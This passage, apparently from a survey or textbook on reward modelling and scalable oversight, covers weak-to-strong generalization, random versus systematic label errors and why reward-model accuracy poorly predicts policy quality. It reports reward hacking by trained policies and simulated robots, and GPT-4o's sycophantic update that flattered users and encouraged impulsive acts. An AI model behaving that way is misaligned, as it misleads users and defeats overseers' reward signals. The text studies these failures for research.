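If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap, and one that scores 62% has recovered a tenth.

On 22 language benchmarks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. An extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even ones that contradict its supervisor, raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest difference in size between student and supervisor. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero to above 40%.

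Students did worst on reward modelling of the three kinds of task. Those trained to predict human preferences between ChatGPT responses usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues list the reason as an open question. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels rose at first and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment added about 5 percentage points to the recovery, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer who needs scalable oversight doesn't have. Training the student first to write the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred, added 10 to 20 points. Combining the two methods raised the recovery to 30 to 40%.

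Copying also limits how much more labels can help. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak supervisor's labels should imitate them perfectly and so do no better than the supervisor. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, apparently because one model's mistakes are hard for another to reproduce. People's mistakes may be easier to reproduce, since language models train on a great deal of human writing.

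Theory offers some reasons why a student can outperform its teacher. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that this can happen in simple regression models when the teacher fitted its own data too closely, or when its built-in preferences suit the problem less well than the student's. In a third, nonlinear model, the student learns the easy features from the teacher and supplies the hard ones from its own earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the effect as complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% and learns from a 70% teacher can reach 75% if each knows things the other doesn't. This suggests that a reward model gains least when it shares the overseer's blind spots.

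Later results for reward models are better than Burns and colleagues' but uneven. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using six public datasets of helpful and harmless responses. With plain training on the weak labels, the larger models beat their teachers in nine of twelve cases, by up to 4.9 points, and fell short in the other three, by up to 3.1. The Llama models recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap. Those percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the gaps were only a few points wide.

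Le and colleagues then tested each reward model on datasets it had not trained on, which had different prompts and annotators. The students averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling on these datasets, compared with 1.0 on their own. Perfect oversight of the training data would have removed only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, because most of the shortfall remained when the same model trained on correct labels. A penalty that keeps the reward model's representations close to those of the original pretrained model reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points and added about 14% to training time in one representative run. These are mostly accuracy figures on fixed pairs of answers, with one small best-of-4 test. Burns and colleagues trained no policy either, and left open whether their reward models would still work under reinforcement learning.

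In Lee and colleagues' full training pipeline, the small labeller's labels agreed with people 62.7% of the time, and the reward model fitted to them did modestly better, at 66.4%. The two figures come from different test sets, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the labels were tested only on pairs where the annotators were confident, which should have favoured the labels. With the large labeller's reasoned labels, however, the reward model agreed with people less often than the labels did, and those labels look more like the ones scalable oversight would produce. A reward model can add less when the overseer is already more knowledgeable.

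### Recursive reward modelling

Besides saving money, reward models in the 2018 DeepMind proposal help the user judge harder tasks. In *recursive reward modelling*, the user first uses a reward model to train an agent on a task simple enough to judge unaided. That agent then helps the user judge a harder task. The user trains a second reward model and a second agent on these assisted judgements, and the process repeats. The proposal's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft in full would be slow and expensive, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper's job is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the helpers with ordinary reward modelling.

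CriticGPT, itself trained against a reward model, is close to a single step of this scheme.

Amortization now happens at every stage, so errors in one reward model can affect the judgements that train the next. If a helper learned to write summaries that read well but leave out plot holes, the user would reward novels with plot holes, and a later helper might learn from reviews of those novels. The proposal calls it an important open question whether such errors accumulate. It suggests countermeasures such as using several agents at once and training agents to look for one another's mistakes. It also warns that the helpers must together cover every aspect of the task, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks.

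Burns and colleagues tested part of this. Instead of having a small model supervise a very large one, they had it supervise a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, and so on up to the largest. The chain helped considerably on chess puzzles, slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Their chain had no human after the first link, whereas recursive reward modelling has the user judge outcomes at every stage. How much the user's judgment helps depends on whether the user can still notice when a helper is wrong.

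## Random and systematic errors in oversight labels

A reward model can correct some of the mistakes in its labels but not others, so the share of wrong labels is an incomplete measure of label quality. A *random error* is a slip by one overseer on one occasion, such as misreading a line or clicking on the wrong answer. A second overseer would probably get the same pair right. A *systematic error* recurs whenever overseers see the same kind of output, such as when most of them miss the hole in the file-opening function because the code reads well.

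Suppose overseers pick the better answer 73% of the time, and the developers buy several labels for each pair and keep the majority's choice. In one case, errors are random, with a 27% chance of a mistake on every pair. In the other, 80% of the pairs are ordinary and overseers get them right 85% of the time, while the remaining 20% contain a well-hidden flaw and overseers get them right only 25% of the time. Single-label accuracy in the second case also averages 73% (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73).

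| Labels per pair | All errors random | Hidden flaws: all pairs | Hidden flaws: ordinary pairs | Hidden flaws: flawed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 85% | 25% |
| 5 | 87% | 80% | 97% | 10% |
| 25 | 99% | 80% | 100% | 0.3% |

Majority voting corrects the labels on ordinary pairs, but once it has done so, more votes don't help. It makes the labels on flawed pairs less accurate, because the majority outvotes the quarter of overseers who noticed the flaw.

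Agreement between overseers is a misleading measure of label quality here. Two overseers who err at random agree on 61% of pairs, while two who share the blind spot agree on 72%, although both groups are equally accurate. A developer who relied on agreement would choose the overseers with the shared blind spot, whose errors can't be removed by averaging.

Developers seldom buy 25 labels for one pair, but fitting a reward model to many labels on similar pairs has a similar effect. Suppose each label flips with probability $\epsilon$, regardless of the pair. An answer that overseers would otherwise prefer with probability $p$ then wins a share $(1-2\epsilon)p + \epsilon$ of the labels. That share stays above one half as long as $p$ is above one half and $\epsilon$ is below it. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a score gap of 2 shrinks to 0.8, but the better answer still scores higher. The policy moves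 less from its starting point, as it would under a stronger KL penalty.

Systematic errors can change which answer scores higher, and even small ones affect the learned reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that depend on the rater's state during labelling. In its example, such an error shifts the preference probability for two equally good answers from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits the labels exactly will then score one answer 0.12 higher. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.05$ in the exact solution), the policy would give the favoured answer 92% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 0.12 more precise without removing the error.

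In the earlier decomposition, the label error $h - g$ covers only systematic errors. Random errors add to the learning error instead, because a reward model trained on few labels partly fits them.

Real labeling errors usually fall between purely random and purely systematic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise in preference data depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Averaging labels still helps on a hard prompt if most overseers get it right. If half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, and if the error rate is higher, adding labels makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

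### The errors that scalable oversight is meant to remove

Collecting more labels is a cheap way to correct random errors. At the prices in the previous section, one $5 judgement by an expert with a critique costs about as much as seven unaided judgements at $0.67. If overseers err at random and are right 73% of the time, a majority of seven is right 91% of the time. With hidden flaws, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and a critique that exposes the flaws can do better. The main reason to pay for scalable oversight is therefore to reduce systematic errors, although a critique will also catch occasional random ones.

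UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Asking seven such judges instead of one would not help. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect training to make these errors worse, because optimization concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems with shared weights and training data may produce more correlated outputs than people do, which would also make a vote among AI judges less useful.

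Scalable oversight methods also have systematic errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving discuss human error as a weak point of debate and sketch a stronger protocol, in which a debater can win if and only if there is an argument that survives a fraction $\epsilon$ of wrong human judgements. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could check $\epsilon$ by experiment, since many of the questions put to the human have no known answer. This is a serious difficulty because developers can estimate random error by asking two people the same question, but need a better source of answers than the overseers to measure systematic error.

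*Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, shows how a study can overstate a protocol's effect on errors in oversight labels. They reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple protocols working, and found that the human evaluators probably owed part of their success to knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### What noisy labels do to a reward model

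Most experiments on label noise create it by flipping labels at random, because that is easy to do and control. In a typical example, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a dataset that pairs images of handwritten digits, where the higher digit is likely to be preferred, and flips 10 to 40% of the labels. The flips don't depend on the images, so these experiments test only random error.

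Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, also tested what they call systematic noise. They fitted reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B to HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people grade each comparison on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In the first test they replaced some grades with random ones. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the better answer on two public benchmarks, where guessing scores 0.5.

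| Grades replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

These figures look robust partly because 50% corruption is milder than it sounds. A grade drawn at random from the seven available favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so only about 21% of all the labels do. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the reward model trained only on random grades scored 0.668 on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 0.398 on RM-Bench's safety questions.

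For the "systematic" test, the researchers moved grades one level up or down with equal chance. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, ranging from 0.808 to 0.846, even when they moved every grade. They think the cut-off points between grades, which their method learns from the data, absorb the bias. But shifts that go up as often as down contain no consistent bias to absorb. The shifts also never reverse a preference, since "slightly better" becomes at worst a tie. In the terms used here, this is a mild form of random error. The researchers did not test overseers who consistently favour a particular kind of bad answer.

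Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied real labeling mistakes in Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, on which Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers had agreed only about 63% of the time. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the difference over the ten models. This average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

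The researchers then compared the original labels in a validation set with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average, 54.4% of pairs with an average near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average. The researchers also split the training data into tenths by this average and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When they flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, the same pairs produced a useful reward model.

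This is a practical way to repair random errors. It works because the models learn a pattern from the other labels, and random errors don't fit it. But if most overseers make the same mistake, the models learn the mistake. In the hidden-flaw example, three quarters of the labels on the flawed pairs are wrong, so the ten models would probably learn to prefer the flawed answer. The labels that looked suspicious would be those of the overseers who noticed the flaw, and flipping them would remove the last correct labels on those pairs. Checking against GPT-4 helps only if GPT-4 doesn't make the same mistake.

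A reward model trained only on the easiest tenth of pairs, those with the highest average, did not perform best either. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns.

### What noisy labels do to a policy

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label noise affects a trained policy. They built a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters and used it to label pairs of answers from a 770-million-parameter policy. They then corrupted between 5 and 50% of the labels and trained the policy on them with DPO. Finally, they measured the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the starting policy's.

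When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the policy won more than half of the comparisons, but training on completely random labels made the policy worse. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help, but dropping the pairs with the least certain labels helped with some types of noise.

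To produce errors, the researchers flipped labels at random, made the overseer less decisive when the two answers were close in quality, or added independent noise to each answer's score. The three methods did similar harm at the same error rate, which shows that the exact form of random error matters little. The researchers concluded more broadly that the rate of errors matters and the type does not, but the experiment doesn't support this because the errors were independent of one another in all three cases.

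Im and Li's theory explains why the damage accelerates. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), they analyse DPO and related methods when each label flips with probability $\epsilon$ and training stops after a limited number of steps. If preferred and rejected examples are well separated in the model's internal representation, the error on new pairs stays close to zero until $\epsilon$ comes near one half. If they are poorly separated, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to

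$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, a developer needs four times as many labels at 25% noise as with perfect labels, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. With a fixed number of labels, accuracy therefore changes little at first as noise increases, then falls quickly. Im and Li found this pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about AI behaviour. The set with the clearer separation tolerated more noise.

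If all errors are random, the formula also gives the value of better oversight. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 30% would help as much as collecting four times as many labels, while cutting it from 20% to 10% would help less than doubling the number of labels. The gain is greatest on the hardest tasks, where unaided overseers do little better than guessing.

Im and Li note that their result also applies when each example has its own error probability, with the average in place of $\epsilon$. But their examples form one cluster of positive cases and one of negative cases, with no separate kind of output on which overseers are consistently wrong. In the hidden-flaw example, the average error rate is a tolerable 27%, but the labels still favour the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs. The policy can avoid learning the wrong preference on those pairs only by generalizing from the ordinary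 pairs despite the labels on the flawed ones. Im and Li expect the guarantee to weaken if someone places the errors in the worst possible way.

Evidence on repeated errors comes mostly from training without a learned reward model, where a program or an AI judge checks each answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such work, finds that systematic errors behave much like noise if the policy cannot turn them into reward. In one case, leaky tests for short programs gave the policy unearned reward, but its accuracy on new problems didn't change, and the share of undeserved passes did not grow over 800 training steps. In another, researchers replaced correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

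However, the review also reports that judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse than its starting point, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment, labels that were only 55% accurate still improved the policy. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but the type of error could plausibly explain the difference. A randomly flipped label misleads the policy once, whereas a judge that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer will reward it each time the policy produces it.

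### Equally accurate labels with different errors

A direct test has to hold accuracy fixed and change only the type of error. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test as part of a study of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method for labelling data without human judgements. ICM starts from a few random labels and has a pretrained model add or revise labels one at a time. It searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it forbids contradictions such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A". The resulting labels reflect a concept the model already has, so their errors are systematic and fall where that concept differs from the truth.

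The researchers compared the ICM labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. A Llama model that saw the ICM labels as examples in its prompt did substantially better on new cases than one that saw the corrupted labels. So random errors did more damage than the errors in the ICM labels, although the voting example might suggest the opposite.

The two results are compatible because they involve different numbers of labels. A prompt has room for only a limited number of examples (160 in one of Wen and colleagues' tasks), too few for random errors to average out. Labels that follow one coherent concept are easier to learn from, and this concept was mostly right. With many more labels, the random errors would matter less, while the errors in the concept would remain. Wen and colleagues did not run the comparison with more labels.

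Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated judgements cannot remove a misconception that the model repeats consistently. The researchers had GPT-4o label each example ten times and fine-tuned a Llama model on the majority verdicts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the Llama model was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels and 90.9% for one trained on ICM labels. ICM fails when the model does not already have the desired concept. The researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

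Unlike most studies of label quality, this one also used the labels to train assistants. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes, and scored the assistants' answers with a separate production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants did equally well on average, even though the reward model trained on ICM labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. The assistant trained with the ICM reward model scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were better. It also learned faster, at 2.5 times the speed on chat tasks.

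This shows that labels with different errors can lead to equally good policies at one amount of training. It is weaker evidence about systematic error, because the gold standard was a learned reward model, which may share mistakes with either set of labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements, where a gold standard is even harder to establish. A reward model trained on 4,000 ICM labels labelled the remaining data for a second reward model. The second model agreed with a held-out set of moral judgements 71 to 75% of the time, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. If the first model had a consistent bias, all the labels it produced would share it.

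### Agreeable answers in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

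Users' preference for agreeable answers is a systematic error, since many users share it and it concerns one kind of answer. OpenAI had plenty of raters, as it reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. More ratings of the same kind would have measured this preference more accurately without correcting it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that the same users might have judged differently over a longer period.

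The checks before launch missed the problem partly because one of them relied on the same judgements. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. A held-out set of thumbs ratings would have had the same flaw, since a model would have scored better on it by predicting the users' bias.

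The case is not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no results from training runs that left out one change at a time. Still, the case shows a kind of error that the noise experiments above leave out, one that most raters share and that a policy can easily learn to exploit. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and letting such concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

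## Why reward model accuracy does not determine policy quality

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels before they train a policy on it. Its *accuracy* is the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer labeled as better, and random guessing gives 50%. This test is much faster and cheaper than training a policy and judging its answers, so accuracy is also the obvious way to check whether better oversight has produced a better reward model.

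But developers want a policy with high gold reward, and a reward model can have high accuracy even when the policy trained on it is bad. One reason is that the test labels usually come from the same overseers as the training labels. In the hidden-flaw example from the previous section, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with 73% of the overseers' labels, while one that copies the majority's mistake on every flawed pair agrees with 83%.

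Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. The reward model in the toy case, which overrates polished wrong answers, was 95% accurate on pairs of the starting policy's answers. It was right about 21% of the time on pairs of best-of-4 answers and practically always wrong on pairs of best-of-16 answers, because the easy comparisons with plainly wrong answers were gone. Low accuracy on the optimized answers means that more optimization of the same kind will make the policy worse, but the policy can still be good at that point, since best-of-4 was correct 90% of the time.

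Finally, accuracy ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores, which affect both what a policy learns and how quickly it learns.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if one policy can have a higher proxy reward than another but a lower gold reward. If a proxy is not hackable, raising the proxy reward can never lower the gold reward.

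Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning both other rooms. The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, unless they all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the gold reward does.

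Language models sample their answers, so infinitely many policies are possible, and a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with gold scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.4 and 1, which ranks every pair correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average gold score of 0.6, while one that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer half the time averages 0.5. The reward model's averages for these policies are 0.4 and 0.5, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

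| Policy | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Half best, half worst | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the gold standard, the middle answer is worth as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best answer and otherwise the worst. By the reward model's scores, it is worth only as much as a gamble with a 40% chance. When the chance of the best answer is between 40% and 60%, training on this perfectly accurate reward model would favour the gamble, although the middle answer is better by the gold standard.

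Skalse and colleagues use the same argument for policies that can randomize freely. They take one policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and compare every other policy with mixtures of the two. If a policy matches one mixture under the gold reward and a different one under the proxy, the two rewards rank that policy and any mixture in between in opposite orders. So an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the gold reward does or score them all equally. For the three answers, the reward model would have to reproduce the gold scores up to a choice of zero point and unit.

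The theorem assumes a finite environment, which suits language models if one treats each prompt as a situation and each complete answer of limited length as an action. It also assumes that the available policies include every small variation on at least one policy. A neural network cannot produce every such variation because it has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible answers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterize such restricted sets of policies. But the example above needs only two policies, so the problem can arise in any model that can learn both.

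They also warn that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never come near the pair of policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. In the toy case, the reward model is unhackable when only best-of-1 and best-of-4 are allowed, but becomes hackable when best-of-16 is added. They therefore suggest limiting the set of policies or the amount of optimization.

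*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also argues that the condition is too restrictive. It calls for a definition that excludes proxies unrelated to the gold reward and sets a threshold below which a result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such a definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the gold reward relative to a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less gold reward than the reference policy. The toy reward model is hackable even under this less restrictive definition. Its scores have a correlation of 0.85 with correctness over the starting policy's answers, but the policy that maximizes them is never correct, while the starting policy is correct 60% of the time.

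### How far a low test error can be trusted

Test accuracy gives some guarantee if the policy's answers stay close to those on which developers tested the reward model. Let $\epsilon$ be the average size of the reward model's scoring error on the starting policy's answers. Best-of-*n* can return an answer only if it is among the *n* samples, so it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as it was under the starting policy. The average error on the answers it returns is therefore at most $n\epsilon$.

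Now compare choosing by reward model with choosing by gold score from the same *n* answers. The answers chosen by the reward model have a gold score within $n\epsilon$ of their proxy score on average. Their proxy score is at least as high as that of the answers chosen by gold score, which is itself within $n\epsilon$ of their gold score. Hence

$$\text{gold reward lost} \le 2n\epsilon$$

In the toy case, the reward model gives 2 points instead of 0 to the 2% of answers that are polished but wrong, so $\epsilon$ is 0.04. At best-of-4, the bound on the loss is 32 percentage points, and the actual loss is 7. Beyond best-of-12, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss. At best-of-1,000, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 points only if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.00005.

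The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning if we replace *n* with the largest factor by which training raises the probability of any answer. That factor can be enormous, because training can make an answer routine that the starting policy would write once in ten million attempts. A low test error then guarantees almost nothing about the policy's quality, although the policy may still turn out well. The bound also concerns errors in the scores, which can be large even when the reward model makes few ranking mistakes.

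### Robots that failed with accurate reward models

Researchers saw this failure in simulated robots before most of the language-model studies. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated robot movements of varying quality and labelled 52,326 pairs of them using each task's true reward. They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

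| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, trained on reward model | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward. In the feeding task, almost all the labelled movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling behind the head, so the robot earned more reward by moving the spoon past the patient.

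More comparisons did not reliably improve the policy. In the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reward model's test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the feeding task, the same increase raised the policy's success rate from 6% to 60%.

Tien and colleagues also simulated overseers who make mistakes. One kind chose between movements with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, and under 3% of its labels were wrong where the researchers counted errors. Compared with training on error-free labels, the resulting policies did much worse, but the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high.

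For the feeding task, the researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is meant to predict policy performance without training a policy. On the movements used for reward learning, the reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean preferences (0.136 compared with 0.165). On the movements that the policies visited during training, it was further away (0.164 compared with 0.130). The differences are modest and come from three runs of one task. But a developer who checked only the movements used for reward learning would have concluded that paying for clean labels had not improved the reward.

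These reward models were small networks that took a few dozen measurements as input, such as joint angles and forces, and started with no prior knowledge of the task. A reward model built from a language model starts with much more knowledge. The failure also didn't occur in every robot task. In a running task where the true reward depended mostly on speed, the reward model was roughly aligned with the true reward after training on 7,140 comparisons.

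### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its score is above the average for the policy's answers. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, there is little to reinforce, even if the tiny differences are all in the right direction. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the gold reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

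$$\text{variance}^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof covers language models that write one token at a time, but it assumes very small training steps and exact gradients. For a simpler kind of policy, with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Training with the inaccurate model is faster because it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others.

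Best-of-*n* is different because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-*n*.

The researchers tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning for six passes through the data. A strong public reward model labelled all the pairs and served as the gold standard, so the labels contained no errors. Five reward models differed only in their mix of training pairs from the starting policy and from a public dataset of other models' answers. The researchers also trained the language model on the gold reward and on a flattened version that kept its rankings but shrank the differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

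| Training signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on starting policy's answers | Accuracy on public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from starting policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from starting policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the unflattened gold reward did worse than one of the learned rewards in the first couple of passes. But over a longer run, the learned rewards stopped helping sooner than the gold reward did, and the policy's gold reward sometimes began to fall. Accuracy therefore matters more as training gets longer, while variance matters most in short runs.

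The rows for the learned reward models matter more for oversight. A developer who tested them on the public dataset would choose the one trained entirely on it, which had 76.2% accuracy there but was the least accurate on the answers the policy wrote. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with reward models of this kind learned poorly and tended to hack the reward, even though every label the reward models had learned from was correct.

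### Correlations between accuracy and policy quality

Proofs and constructed cases show that a reward model's accuracy can be a misleading guide to policy quality. To find out how often it is, researchers optimize a policy against each of many reward models and check whether the more accurate models give better policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found the closest relationship. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers scored 113 reward models on it. They also had each model choose the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on those tests was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) describes a similar pattern for best-of-*n* on code and mathematics.

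When Malik and colleagues trained the same policy by reinforcement learning on 17 of the reward models, the relationship between reward model accuracy and policy quality mostly disappeared. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all raised that average to about 60, while those with lower scores helped less. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline, the stage at which a less accurate reward model would do the most harm.

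*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine reward models by training a policy with each and having people compare the results. Each reward model chose preferred and rejected answers from the same 128,000 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers trained a copy of that model on each set of choices with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes. The reward models' accuracy on earlier votes from the same site had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' ratings, but with nine reward models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Four of the nine trained models were rated slightly below the original Llama model, including the one trained with the largest reward model.

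The same kind of user cast the votes in the accuracy test and the votes that rated the policies. A bias shared by those users, as in the GPT-4o case, would therefore not lower the 0.77 correlation.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* goes further and claims that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for different lengths of time to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers, then used them to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models. Reward models of middling accuracy produced the best policies. But the gold standard for judging the results was another set of reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The most accurate reward models being tested reached 69%, 77% and 70%, so the standard was only slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues also stopped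 each run when the policy had moved too far from its starting point, and they used a single dataset and one reward model design. Their result is weak evidence that higher accuracy does harm, though it fits the other evidence that accuracy alone is a poor guide to policy quality.

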